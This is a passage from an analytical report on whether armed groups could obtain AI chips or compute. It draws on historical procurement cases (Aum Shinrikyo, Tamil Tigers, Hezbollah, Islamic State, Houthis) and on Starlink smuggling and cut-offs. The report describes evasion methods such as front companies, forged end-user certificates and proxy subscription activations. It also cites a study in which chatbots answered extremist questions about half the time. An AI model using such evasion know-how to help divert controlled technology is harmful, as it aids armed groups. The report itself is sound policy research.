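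### BIS's officers and money abroad

BIS stations export control officers at American embassies and consulates to carry out post-shipment verifications. It has had roughly a dozen of them worldwide in recent years. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald pointed out in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia.

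Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026, and this money has to cover licensing, rule-writing and investigations as well as foreign inspections. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) puts the hardware in four American prosecutions at roughly $974 million. That total mixes wire payments with the value of goods and includes some goods that agents intercepted, but it is about four times the 2026 budget. The Applied Materials penalty also exceeded that budget.

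More officers would allow more visits, but officers also need the host government's cooperation. This is one reason Singapore's offer to facilitate checks matters, even though Singapore won't enforce the rules itself.

### Cryptocurrency mining in poorly governed places

Bitcoin mining is the nearest precedent for large-scale computing in places with weak or contested government. Miners run machines that make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle and earn bitcoin when one is right. Electricity is their main running cost, so they look for places where it is subsidised or easy to steal.

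Iran has a strong state but poor control over Bitcoin mining. Elliptic, a cryptocurrency analysis company, estimated in May 2021 that about 4.5% of the world's Bitcoin mining took place there. The same month, after blackouts in several cities, President Hassan Rouhani banned mining for four months and said that about 85% of the country's mining was unlicensed. Exiled opposition groups accuse the Revolutionary Guard, a state force that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, of protecting and running mines. These groups want to discredit the government, and Iran publishes no ownership records that would confirm or refute the accusation.

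The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that Libya, which has two rival administrations and many militias, accounted for about 0.6% of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2021. In 2023 Libyan authorities arrested 50 Chinese nationals at a cryptocurrency mine in the city of Zliten.

Abkhazia, a Russian-backed breakaway region of Georgia, gets cheap power from a dam on the Enguri river. Around the end of 2018, when the grid was under strain, its power company cut off 15 cryptocurrency mines that together drew almost 9 megawatts. About 13,000 H100 chips would draw the same amount, not counting the rest of their servers. Mining continued despite bans, and the authorities blamed it for further blackouts.

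Power shortages in Iran and Abkhazia turned hidden cryptocurrency mining into a public problem. A cluster of AI chips on the same grids would be just as conspicuous and far more fragile. Each mining machine works alone and needs hardly any internet capacity, so its owner loses only time in a power cut, whereas a large training run depends on thousands of chips working together without interruption. A single server running an open-weight model is closer to a mining machine, since it can work alone and restart after a blackout. The mining precedent therefore makes small AI installations in such places plausible, but it is little evidence for large ones.

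### Scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia

Criminal groups in Myanmar and Cambodia run guarded compounds where workers defraud people over the internet. In August 2023 the UN Human Rights Office estimated that they were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to do this work. The compounds show what kind of online business can survive in places like these and what it relies on, although none of the public AI chip cases involves one.

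Cambodia's government controls its territory, so the problem there is enforcement. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running forced-labour compounds and laundering the profits, partly through Bitcoin mines in Laos and Texas. Cambodia sent him to China in January 2026, and no American court has tried the charges.

In eastern Myanmar, an armed group provides the protection. When the US Treasury sanctioned the Karen National Army in May 2025, it said the militia leased land to criminal groups, guarded compounds and sold them electricity. Much of the area's power came from Thailand. In February 2025 Thailand cut its supply to five places in Myanmar to pressure the compounds, some of which turned to diesel generators and satellite internet. Thai officials put the lost supply at about 20 megawatts. That could have powered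 at most the chips in about 3,600 eight-chip H100 servers, with nothing left for cooling or for the towns.

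## How have armed groups diverted controlled technology in the past?

No public case about AI chips has an armed group as the buyer. But armed groups have been buying other controlled technology for decades, and courts, sanctions officials and weapons investigators have worked out in some detail how they did it. The five cases below concern weapons, industrial materials and electronics.

The evidence is stronger for the Tamil Tigers than for Hezbollah. Members of the Tigers' purchasing network pleaded guilty in American courts, whereas the case against Hezbollah's suppliers rests on a sanctions notice, which the US Treasury can issue without proving its claims in court.

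### Aum Shinrikyo

Members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. Followers had to hand over their property, and the Japanese government estimated the group's assets at about $1 billion. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is the main account of the group's purchases abroad. The subcommittee's staff compiled it seven months after the attack from subpoenaed records, interviews and press reports.

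Aum wanted laboratory equipment, lasers, software for designing molecules, gas masks and a helicopter. Its most useful cover was Maha Posya, a real business that sold computers in Japan and so had an ordinary reason to import electronics and send money abroad. The group's New York office was a registered religious non-profit that sold fewer than 100 books a year and had at most a few dozen active members, but it also made purchases for the organisation in Japan.

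In June 1994 Maha Posya hired an American export agent, International Computers and Peripherals (ICP), whose partners were looking for Japanese clients. By the end of the year the two companies had done a few million dollars' worth of business, mostly in computer parts. Then Aum's buyer, Yasuo Hiramatsu, began asking for thousands of serum bottles, and eventually for arms, a plane and container ships. ICP replied that it couldn't get them and suggested he try the US Chamber of Commerce. ICP kept the account, and in March 1995 it was about to forward a consignment that included gas masks when someone in Japan telephoned to warn that the customer was killing people, so it called the shipment back.

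Other American sellers had doubts earlier. In August 1993 Zygo, a Connecticut company, quoted about $103,000 for a laser measuring system. It then grew suspicious and contacted the export licensing authorities, and the sale never went through. Hobart Laser Products tried in March 1995 to find out why Aum needed a $450,000 laser immediately, but got no clear answer. It could not have met the deadline anyway, because it builds such machines to order.

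Tripos, a software company in St Louis, distrusted Hiramatsu from early on because he would not describe his company or what he planned to do. It still installed software worth more than $507,000 on Aum's computer for a 30-day trial. After the attack, US law enforcement intercepted the disk drive on its way to Tokyo.

Cache Scientific in Oregon sold Aum Shinrikyo its most basic modelling software for $2,995. Its only contact with the buyer was a telephone call, an order and a shipment. A small order like this gives a seller little reason to ask questions and little time to become suspicious.

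Export controls played little part in Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to acquire technology. Some of the software it sought needed permission for export to countries such as China but not to Japan, where the group was based. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that controls aimed at countries do not affect a group based in an unrestricted one. A list of banned groups would not have helped either, because the American authorities had not recognised Aum as a threat. A senior law enforcement official told the subcommittee, "They weren't on our radar screen."

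Australian customs officers came closest to interrupting Aum. In April 1993, the group tried to buy a remote sheep station in Western Australia for cash. When the owner refused, it set up two local companies and bought the station through one of them for about $400,000. In September its leader, Asahara, flew in with 24 followers and so much excess baggage that customs searched everyone. The officers seized chemicals, some of them in containers marked as hand soap. Two members pleaded guilty to carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft and paid fines of about $1,750 each.

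The seizure delayed Aum only briefly. Aum had its estate agent and its geologist, both Australians, buy replacements from local wholesalers, and it paid in cash. The immigration department, acting on police information, refused Asahara a visa when he tried to return the next month, but two other members got in and stayed at the property until April 1994. Australian investigators found traces of nerve agent there only after the Tokyo attack. Japanese police later arrested both men the Australian court had fined.

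Aum also disguised transfers abroad as computer purchases. Japanese companies had to report transfers abroad of more than 5 million yen, and Maha Posya reported its payments to a purchasing company in Taiwan as the cost of computer parts. Japanese newspapers, citing police, put the payments at about $25 million over two years, but Maha Posya had bills for only about $1 million worth of parts. Other press reports, which the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also cites, say that Aum's computer business paid a Taiwanese company about $300 million over three years. The two sums may cover different companies, but neither is firm enough to show how much Aum spent on weapons. The transfer reports did not match the company's invoices, but apparently nobody compared them in time.

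Aum's buying stopped only after the attack, when Japanese police arrested about 400 members. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), the evidence that quickly led police to the group, including suspicious purchases by its dummy companies, had been available all along. Neighbours, parents of members and journalists had been complaining for years.

Yuki, Hough and Sageman (2011), drawing on interviews with former Aum leaders, believe the case has lessons about terrorist groups worldwide. The lessons on purchasing apply somewhat less widely, because few groups have a billion dollars and a chain of legitimate shops to spend it through, as Aum did.

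### The Tamil Tigers

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, usually known as the Tamil Tigers, fought the Sri Lankan government for a separate state from 1983 to 2009. *Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam's (LTTE) International Organization and Operations* (Chalk, 1999), a paper for the Canadian intelligence service, describes the group's department for buying abroad. Some of the paper's information came from Sri Lankan officials, who were at war with the group. The department was called KP after its head, Kumaran Pathmanathan, who had more than 20 passports and allegedly held bank accounts in London, Frankfurt, Athens and elsewhere. Its staff had no formal military training but learned to forge documents, ship freight and invest money.

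The department ran at least ten freighters, most of them under the flags of Panama, Honduras or Liberia, where registration was easy. Front companies in Asia owned the ships. About 95% of the time the ships carried ordinary cargoes such as timber, tea and fertiliser, which earned money and gave them a reason to call at ports from Japan to Ukraine. The rest of the time they carried weapons. Singapore and Hong Kong were the network's communications centres because they had good banks and were on major shipping routes. The Tigers also liked to buy computers, electronics and outboard motors in Singapore.

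In August 1994 one of these ships left Ukraine with 60 tons of explosives. Carlton Trading, a front company in Dhaka, had arranged the sale with a forged end-user certificate that named Bangladesh's armed forces as the recipient. Some of the cargo went into the truck bomb that destroyed much of Colombo's financial district in January 1996.

Three years later the Tigers stole 32,400 mortar bombs that Sri Lanka's defence ministry had ordered from a state-owned company in Zimbabwe for about $3 million. An Israeli subcontractor, whom the Tigers had apparently bribed, let one of their freighters collect the bombs in Mozambique, then told the Sri Lankan government that the cargo was on its way. The government learned what had happened only after the Tigers sent a fax to the American embassy claiming to have hijacked a ship. Later inquiries found that the freighter was missing from the Lloyd's shipping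 register, so the defence ministry could have discovered that something was wrong with it before the bombs were loaded.

The Tigers paid for most of this with money from Tamils living abroad. Sri Lankan officials told Chalk that 80 to 90 per cent of the group's war funds came from overseas after it lost the Jaffna peninsula in the mid-1990s. Some donors believed in the cause, some were migrants who depended on the group for jobs, housing or papers, and some thought they were paying for medical and social work. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Plead Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support to the LTTE* describes how the group's American branch collected millions of dollars and laundered the money through a charity, the Tamil Rehabilitation Organization.

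That release also covers Pratheepan Thavaraja, the Tigers' principal buyer from 2002 to 2006. Indonesian authorities detained him in Jakarta in January 2007, and he pleaded guilty in New York in 2009. Prosecutors considered his nine-year sentence too low, but an appeal court upheld it. *United States v. Pratheepan Thavaraja* (Chin, 2014), the court's opinion, says that he bought at least $20 million worth of weapons and materials. The Justice Department gives the same figure as the total for a spreadsheet of "priority" items to buy, found on his laptop. If the court's number comes from that list, it measures what the Tigers wanted, not what they received. The Sri Lankan government seized arms whose serial numbers matched his purchase orders, so some weapons certainly arrived.

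Undercover work exposed several other buyers. In July 2006 a Tiger supporter telephoned an FBI informant who he thought knew a black-market arms dealer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Arrested by the FBI* (2006), three men then drove from Canada to meet two undercover officers on Long Island and discussed a price between $900,000 and $937,500. They suggested paying through Switzerland or the Caribbean and taking delivery from ship to ship in the Indian Ocean. Two of those involved later received prison terms of 26 and 14 years (U.S. Department of Justice, 2010). In another American case, two Indonesians, one a retired marine general, received sentences of 37 and 30 months, according to the department.

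The group's smaller purchases look more like the trade in AI hardware. The 2006 complaints list cameras, computers, satellite equipment and mobile phone towers among the things the defendants asked about or bought, often by email. Suresh Sriskandarajah, a Canadian, admitted trying to obtain night-vision equipment and software for designing ships and submarines, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian National Pleads Guilty To Conspiring To Provide Material Support*. The department has also said he used students as couriers to take prohibited items into Tiger territory.

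The arrests removed important buyers, but the network lost its purpose only when the Sri Lankan army defeated the Tigers in May 2009.

### False end-user certificates

An end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will ultimately use an exported good and for what. Governments ask for one before licensing a weapons sale, and sellers of other controlled goods often ask for something similar. A certificate is only useful if somebody verifies it. A single enquiry to Bangladesh's defence ministry would probably have exposed the forged certificate from Dhaka.

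Some false end-user certificates have real signatures. Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?* (2008) reports that an arms trafficker could buy a signed and stamped blank from a corrupt official for as little as $200, and that often nobody checked whether such papers were authentic. Comparing the signature with a sample would not expose such a certificate. An official in the exporting country would have to ask the buyer's government whether it had ordered the goods, without going through the person who signed.

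Sri Lanka really had ordered the mortar bombs from Zimbabwe, so no check on the customer would have found a problem. The fraud was in the transport, and only a check on the ship or prompt confirmation of delivery could have revealed it.

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the buyer was real but lied about keeping the servers, so confirming its signature would not have exposed the lie.

### Hezbollah

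Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia and political party, used a Beirut trading group, Stars Group Holding, to buy parts for its drones. On 10 July 2014 the US Treasury sanctioned the group along with subsidiaries and several people accused of buying for it. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Procurement Agents of Hizballah Front Company Based in Lebanon* alleges that Hezbollah secretly obtained electronics and other technology through this network from suppliers around the world, and used the resulting drones in Syria and over Israel.

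Hezbollah bought drone components through offices in Dubai and China. According to Business Recorder's *US blacklists Hezbollah agents buying drone components* (2014), it acquired engines, communications and navigation equipment, and electronics from suppliers in the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia. A supplier would have seen an order from an electronics trader in a commercial city, and the address would not have suggested a link to Lebanon.

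Associated Press (2014) quotes a statement that the network used false end-user certificates and mislabelled air waybills (air cargo documents) to get round export restrictions and hide Hezbollah's role. The false papers suggest that some of the goods were controlled, or at least that suppliers asked where the goods were going, since buyers of unrestricted parts would have had less need to lie.

The public learned of the network from the Treasury, which relied on its own evidence and did not have to test it in court. The sanctions froze any assets the companies had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with them. This would stop a careful American supplier from selling to a sanctioned company, but it could not close an office in Dubai or Beirut or prevent a trader from registering a new company.

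### Islamic State

Islamic State, which controlled large parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014, made many of its own weapons and needed a steady supply of materials for them. Conflict Armament Research, a London-based organisation, sent teams to document the remains of these weapons. Its report *Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs* covers 20 months of fieldwork up to February 2016. Most of the parts in the group's bombs were commercial goods that needed no export licence and that governments watched far less closely than weapons.

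To trace a recovered part, an investigator photographs it, notes any serial or batch number and asks the manufacturer who bought it. The buyer is usually a distributor, and the investigator asks each successive buyer the same question until one has no records or refuses to answer. This identifies the last known lawful owner and the date of the sale, but it doesn't show that anyone in the chain knew where the goods would end up.

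The investigators traced goods the group had used to more than 50 companies in at least 20 countries that had made or distributed them, HSToday reported. They also found that materials moved through the group's supply chains very quickly. Tracing happens after the goods have been used, so the next order may already be in transit by the time a supplier is identified.

The main route ran through southern Turkey. A document that Syrian opposition forces recovered in 2015 indicated that the group worked with established smugglers, who paid local Turkish officials to let goods through the Akçakale border crossing. Turkey had a functioning state and customs service, so its role was more like Malaysia's in the chip trade than like that of Libya or Somalia.

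A second study, Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020), followed the people and the money. It took 18 months and found front companies, false names and purchasers who acted for someone else. DW's *Study shows how IS built arsenal in Middle East* (2020) gives three of its examples:

- A small phone shop bought six tons of aluminium paste.
- A fertiliser dealer was interested in 78 tons of a food additive.
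- A British company ordered motion-control software from the United States, and a luxury car-hire firm in Turkey paid the bill.

In each of these cases, a supplier could have seen the problem without secret intelligence, because the goods did not fit the buyer's business or the money came from a company with no obvious part in the sale. There were similar warning signs in the chip cases, where a Tampa property company ordered GPUs and shipping firms paid Earthmade.

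*IS built up arsenal after 'red flags' ignored* (Lauras, 2020) reports that investigators concluded both governments and suppliers had missed or disregarded such warnings. That is probably fair for an order as strange as the phone shop's, but the investigators started from purchases they already knew to be suspect. Distributors also get odd orders from honest customers, and without knowing how many, it is hard to say how much trouble a stricter rule would have caused or how many suspicious orders would have been missed among the harmless ones.

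Islamic State lost its last territory in 2019, which ended its large-scale production. Experts told Lauras that its technical knowledge and commercial contacts had survived.

### The Houthis

The Houthis, who control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, have been under a UN arms embargo since 2015. A panel of experts monitors the embargo for the Security Council. About seven years into Yemen's war, the panel reported that the group was buying critical weapon parts from companies in Europe and Asia through a complex network of intermediaries that hid who was receiving them. According to TRENDS MENA, the panel did not confirm American and Saudi allegations that Iran was directly involved in breaking the embargo. Iran says it supports the Houthis politically but denies helping them get arms.

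The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen reported similar findings in its 2025 annual report, delivered with its *Letter dated 15 October 2025 from the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Panel of Experts Confirm Growing Houthi Threats in Yemen and Across Region*, the panel thought asset freezes and travel bans had only a limited effect because the Houthis evaded them through intermediaries and front companies in the region. The Houthis also run the capital and its ministries, so they can raise money at home, which a foreign asset freeze does not affect.

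The UN panel attributed most of the increase in cargo seizures to a change of route. The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025) reports that American and Israeli air strikes had closed port facilities in Houthi territory, so shipments went to Aden, a port under the rival government, where officials who wanted to stop the goods could open the containers. The same cargo could have passed unnoticed through Hodeidah, a port the Houthis controlled.

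The panel also asked for stronger UN inspections of ships bound for Houthi ports. According to the United Nations, France's delegate regretted at a 2025 Security Council meeting on the sanctions that the resolution left out earlier proposals for new measures at sea and tighter control of dual-use components (parts with both civilian and military uses). The Houthis were still buying such components at the end of that year.

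### The five cases compared

| Group | What it sought | Cover | Payment | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Laboratory equipment, software, lasers | Computer retailer and religious non-profit; companies in Australia and Taiwan | Cash, and transfers declared as computer parts | Several American sellers; Australian customs | Arrests after the 1995 attack |
| Tamil Tigers | Weapons, explosives, electronics | Front companies, freighters and charities in many countries | Donations from abroad, foreign bank accounts | FBI informant; police in several countries | Military defeat in 2009 |
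| Hezbollah | Drone engines and electronics | Trading group in Lebanon, Dubai and China | Probably through the trading companies | US Treasury | No known end |
| Islamic State | Commercial materials and components | Small companies in Turkey and elsewhere | Sometimes by unrelated companies | Investigators, after the goods had been used | Loss of territory by 2019 |
| Houthis | Weapon components | Intermediaries and front companies | Through intermediaries | UN panel; officials in Aden | Still going on in late 2025 |

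The common claim that armed groups buy ordinary goods in small lots is only partly accurate. Most of what Islamic State bought and much of what Aum bought was ordinary. Hezbollah apparently needed false certificates, so some of its purchases were probably restricted, and the Tigers bought weapons outright. Some orders were also large. A phone shop ordered six tons of aluminium paste, and the Tigers moved explosives by the shipload. Investigators are least likely to find single purchases of a few thousand dollars, like Aum's from Cache Scientific, so the known cases can't show how common they are.

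All five groups relied on go-betweens, but there is much less evidence that these were trusted relatives. The core members of Aum's and the Tigers' networks shared a faith or a cause, which probably made them harder to infiltrate or bribe. They also used paid outsiders, some of whom, such as ICP's partners and Aum's Australian geologist, may not have known whom they were serving. Such people are a weak point for the buyer. ICP stopped a shipment after one telephone call, without a court order.

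These schemes came to light in several ways. Zygo is the only seller in these cases known to have gone to the authorities before the buyer's purpose became public. Tripos and Hobart had doubts but were still negotiating in the month of the subway attack. Informants were most important in the cases against the Tigers, whose buyers had to approach strangers for weapons they couldn't buy in a shop. Investigators used recovered parts to identify Islamic State's suppliers and to help confirm what Thavaraja had bought.

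None of these discoveries shut down a whole network. Aum collapsed because of its own attack, and the Tigers and Islamic State lost wars. The two groups that kept their territory, Hezbollah and the Houthis, went on operating under sanctions. These cases overrepresent failures of export controls, because a group that could not buy what it wanted rarely became dangerous enough to prompt a Senate inquiry or a UN panel. Seller checks may have stopped other groups early on. Even so, the cases give little support to the idea that export controls alone can cut off a determined group.

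### Where the comparison with computing holds

The clues that suppliers overlooked would also appear in the sale of a few servers. A buyer may have no business reason to want them, an unrelated company may pay, or the customer may refuse to describe the use. Country-based controls would have the same gap, because the American headquarters test would not catch a group that operates in Japan or any other unrestricted country. A list of banned groups helps only if officials already know the group and the seller recognizes its front. The United States put the Tigers on its terrorist list in 1997, three years after the explosives left Ukraine.

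The sums are much smaller than in the Chinese cases. Super Micro could not easily drop a customer as large as Company-1, whereas Zygo gave up a sale of about $103,000. A supplier can afford to lose a sale that small, but it may also spend very little time checking the buyer.

Armed groups have to replace explosives and drones as they use them, and every order is another chance for someone to notice. The Tamil Tigers kept a fleet at sea partly for this reason. Chips also wear out, but they can run for years. A group that wanted to run an open-weight model could buy a server once and not deal with a supplier again until something broke. A diesel generator could supply the server's electricity. Training a large model would take a data centre, which is much harder to hide or defend.

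Tracing would also work less well for AI compute. Investigators found Islamic State's suppliers through the numbers on weapon fragments. A leaflet translated with a model, or software made with one, has no part number that leads back to a chip. The server has part numbers, but it can stay far from the fighting, and investigators may never see it.

Renting changes the seller's position most. Tripos let a suspicious customer keep its software on the customer's own machine, and had to rely on the police to recover the disk after the news from Tokyo broke. If the program had run on Tripos's computers, as a closed model runs on its developer's, the company could have ended the customer's access that day. A company that rents out AI chips can do the same, and it stays in contact with the customer throughout the lease. But the customer never has to take delivery of anything, so customs would have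 no baggage to search or waybill to check. Detection would depend on the payments, the logins and how willing the company was to investigate.

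## Have armed groups obtained satellite internet, AI models or computing power?

Armed groups have obtained hundreds of satellite internet terminals, and some use ordinary AI tools for propaganda. No public record shows an armed group buying restricted AI chips or renting a large cluster of them.

Satellite internet is the best available comparison for rented computing power and closed models, because its supplier can also cut off a user remotely. The American rocket company SpaceX runs the largest such service, Starlink. Customers buy a small dish, called a terminal, and a monthly subscription, and the terminal is useless once SpaceX stops serving it.

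### Starlink in Sudan and the Sahel

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that has fought Sudan's army since April 2023, got Starlink terminals although SpaceX did not offer the service in Sudan. A reseller told AFP that the kits came in illegally through Libya, South Sudan and Eritrea, according to TRT World's *Smuggled Starlink dishes bring internet lifeline in war-torn Sudan*. Some expensive subscriptions let customers carry a terminal across borders, so one activated abroad could work in Sudan. But AFP found that none of the advertised subscriptions allowed the use it saw there, and SpaceX did not explain the discrepancy.

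Geeska relays reports that the RSF's deputy commander, Abdel Rahim Dagalo, directly oversaw the purchase of hundreds of Starlink terminals from traders in the United Arab Emirates. On the black market a terminal cost about $2,500, roughly five times the official price. Western diplomats told Bloomberg that the RSF used Starlink for logistics, Quartz reported. The RSF also made money from the service. In one village, RSF men set up a dish in the square every morning and charged people to connect. In another, they took about $140 a day from an internet café.

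Sudan's government banned Starlink terminals in December 2023 but partly relented two months later, when the army said it would donate some to residents of Omdurman. The RSF kept using them despite the ban. Africa Intelligence's *Starlink proves to be double-edged sword for Hemeti* (2026) describes the terminals as a tool for running RSF operations in November 2026. In October 2026, the medical charity MSF asked the RSF commander in Central Darfur to remove Starlink networks from a teaching hospital, according to allAfrica's *MSF Calls for Stronger Security Measures to Protect Its Work* (2026).

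Most civilians in western Sudan have no internet connection except by satellite. Madibu's *Three Years of Blackouts in Western Sudan* quotes an employee of the phone company Zain, who said that the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) authorities in West Darfur had shut off Zain's network and that the company could restore service at once. If so, the RSF shut down the competitor to a satellite service it profits from. Others blame the army for earlier shutdowns in RSF territory.

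The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime found that JNIM, al-Qaida's branch in the Sahel, and Islamic State's West African branch both use Starlink. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Starlink en Afrique* (2026) reports that smugglers brought some of their kits from Nigeria, where the service was legal, through Niger. Nigerian troops had seized about 400 terminals from Boko Haram and the Islamic State branch by May 2026.

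Governments in the region tried bans and registration. Mali banned Starlink in March 2024, and three months later JNIM published a video of its fighters using it near Gao. Niger licensed the service and has required users to register every device since March 2025, but its border officers still confiscate smuggled kits. National registers are limited because SpaceX manages the terminals from the United States and local officials cannot see which ones are active.

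In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, satellite links now let members of the Allied Democratic Forces, an Islamic State affiliate, convert cryptocurrency into mobile money from remote bush without phone coverage, according to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026).

### Russian units in Ukraine

The Russian army's use of Starlink led to the clearest test of a remote cut-off, though the army is not an armed group in the sense used here. American sanctions forbid selling the service to Russia. *How Russia Is Using Starlink for War*, from the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, describes resellers in the Emirates, the Netherlands and Hong Kong and customs papers that listed terminals as "other electronic component". *16+ companies. 10 countries. One diversion network. Sayari traced every Starlink terminal*, by Power, identifies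 at least 16 companies in the trade. Sayari sells corporate data, so it has an interest in showing that such networks are traceable, and the claim to have traced every terminal is hard to believe because Russian troops had thousands.

Companies moved the hardware, but The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that front people in third countries activated the subscriptions in their own names. SpaceX saw a paying customer and had no corporate owner to look up.

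Ukraine's military intelligence first accused Russian troops of using Starlink in February 2024. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, denied that the company had sold any terminals to Russia, directly or indirectly. Two years later, after Russia had begun mounting terminals on attack drones, SpaceX and Ukraine blocked connections from terminals moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, then restricted service in Ukraine to terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities.

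The list took effect around 5 February 2026, and unregistered terminals failed all along the front. *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian adviser who said that Russian command had collapsed. But in the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, one commander in the field said that assaults had slowed, while two others had noticed no effect. The Insider links the cut-off to a Ukrainian offensive that retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, though other factors may have contributed to those gains.

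Some Ukrainian units that had not registered also lost service. One officer said two of her combat positions had no communications until her unit found another system. The Russians advertised for civilians in Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names, according to *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* (Thubron, 2026). By making access harder to get, the list created a market for people who could get terminals approved.

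A satellite internet company can cut off either army in a war. On 14 October 2026 SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals that Ukrainian troops were using at the front, which slowed their drones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says SpaceX did so at the White House's request.

### Scam compounds and rebels in Myanmar

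Criminal compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand turned to Starlink as Thailand cut their internet lines. The anti-trafficking group International Justice Mission counted 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds in April 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?*. In March 2025, Thai officers intercepted 38 terminals in a pickup truck near the border, according to The Record's *Thai officers intercept Starlink transmitters allegedly headed for Myanmar scam centers*.

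In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits near suspected scam compounds in Myanmar. A company executive presented this as SpaceX's own initiative, but The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes that politicians had been pressing for it. US authorities then obtained warrants to seize more terminals.

The scam compounds moved deeper into Myanmar, where AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* found at least 25 new ones by mid-2026, and scammers at 13 or more of them had gone online through Starlink between March and May. A UN report in July said that police action in the region had "displaced and dispersed" the networks, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar leader says Starlink used by scam centres*.

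On 2 July 2026 SpaceX began restricting Starlink terminals that were operating outside their subscription region or had been roaming for too long, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access*. The restrictions cover almost every terminal in Myanmar, not only those in the compounds, because SpaceX does not officially sell the service there.

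In territory held by the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA), an armed group that the United States has sanctioned for supporting scam centres, scam operators had been paying up to 300,000 baht for a Starlink terminal that normally cost about 30,000. By August they had switched to fibre-optic cable that runs from the town of Myawaddy past the DKBA's headquarters, according to Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails*.

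Other users could not lay a cable. The human-rights group Athan estimated that more than a fifth of Myanmar's Starlink devices lost service between June and October. The New York Sun's *SpaceX’s Crackdown on Scammers Is Quietly Killing Burma’s Hospitals Too* reports that a hospital in Karenni State lost its connection, and the only explanation was a message about a rule violation. In late November another 120 terminals went offline in Rakhine State (DVB's *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline* (2026)).

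People also died when air-raid warnings failed to arrive. On 1 September, government aircraft bombed a mine at Maw Chi and killed five people after a terminal in the rebels' warning system had lost service (Internazionale's *La ribellione indebolita dai capricci di Starlink* (2026)). On 7 November, the military bombed a village in Sagaing and killed eleven people, four of them children. In Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026), a resident said that local resistance forces had known of the raid but could not pass the warning on. Both accounts come from people on the rebels' side, but they agree that a working connection would have carried the warnings.

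The rebels are also armed groups, and a terminal that warns miners of an air strike may carry orders to fighters, so SpaceX cannot separate civilian from military use by location alone. Burma News International's *255 CSOs Urge SpaceX to Spare Civilian Starlink Access in Myanmar* reports that a coalition of civil-society groups asked the company in July to target the scam gangs instead.

In Ukraine, a government that SpaceX trusted could vouch for each user, but Myanmar's government is at war with many of the people who need the service, and Sudan's is fighting the RSF. Internazionale writes that aid workers in Myanmar have heard rumours of an approved list at the US State Department, but nobody seems to know how to get on it.

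Smuggled satellite terminals in Myanmar now cost as much as $8,500, which a fraud business can earn back but a village clinic usually can't. Controls that work mainly by raising the price are therefore likely to cut off the poorest users first, whether or not they are the dangerous ones.

### What armed groups do with AI

The UN Security Council team that monitors al-Qaida and Islamic State has published the most detailed official account of armed groups' use of AI. Its report covers June to December 2025 and relies on information from governments. The team found that the groups had become more skilled with AI, "primarily in propaganda", where they combined it with visual effects to radicalise and recruit. They also used AI translation to reach audiences in several languages quickly. The team said this was not a step change in capability.

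Al-Shabaab, al-Qaida's affiliate in Somalia, is the main exception to the pattern of armed groups using AI for propaganda. The team lists AI, along with encrypted messaging and satellite phones, among the tools the group uses to protect its operations and avoid interception, but doesn't explain how the group uses AI. It also doesn't name a model or describe any purchase, front company or false account.

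Speeches at the UN have been more alarming and less specific. At a February meeting, speakers warned the Security Council about Islamic State's use of "advanced artificial intelligence" (United Nations, 2026). At about the same time, Alexandre Zouev, the UN's acting counter-terrorism chief, said that terrorist groups increasingly used AI to radicalise and recruit people (UN News, 2026). His statement agrees with the monitoring team's findings and adds no new kind of use.

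Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps online platforms find terrorist material, reported in 2023 that it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. Academic work on chatbots has mostly tested what they will answer. *Generating Terror* (2024), by Gabriel Weimann and colleagues, reports that five chatbots gave usable responses about half the time to questions an extremist might ask. Researchers asked the questions, so the result shows a weakness in the chatbots' safeguards rather than use by any group, and the models tested are now old.

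Most confirmed cases of violent people consulting chatbots involve individuals rather than armed groups. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said a soldier had used ChatGPT while planning an explosion outside a hotel. He was not known to be acting for an armed group.

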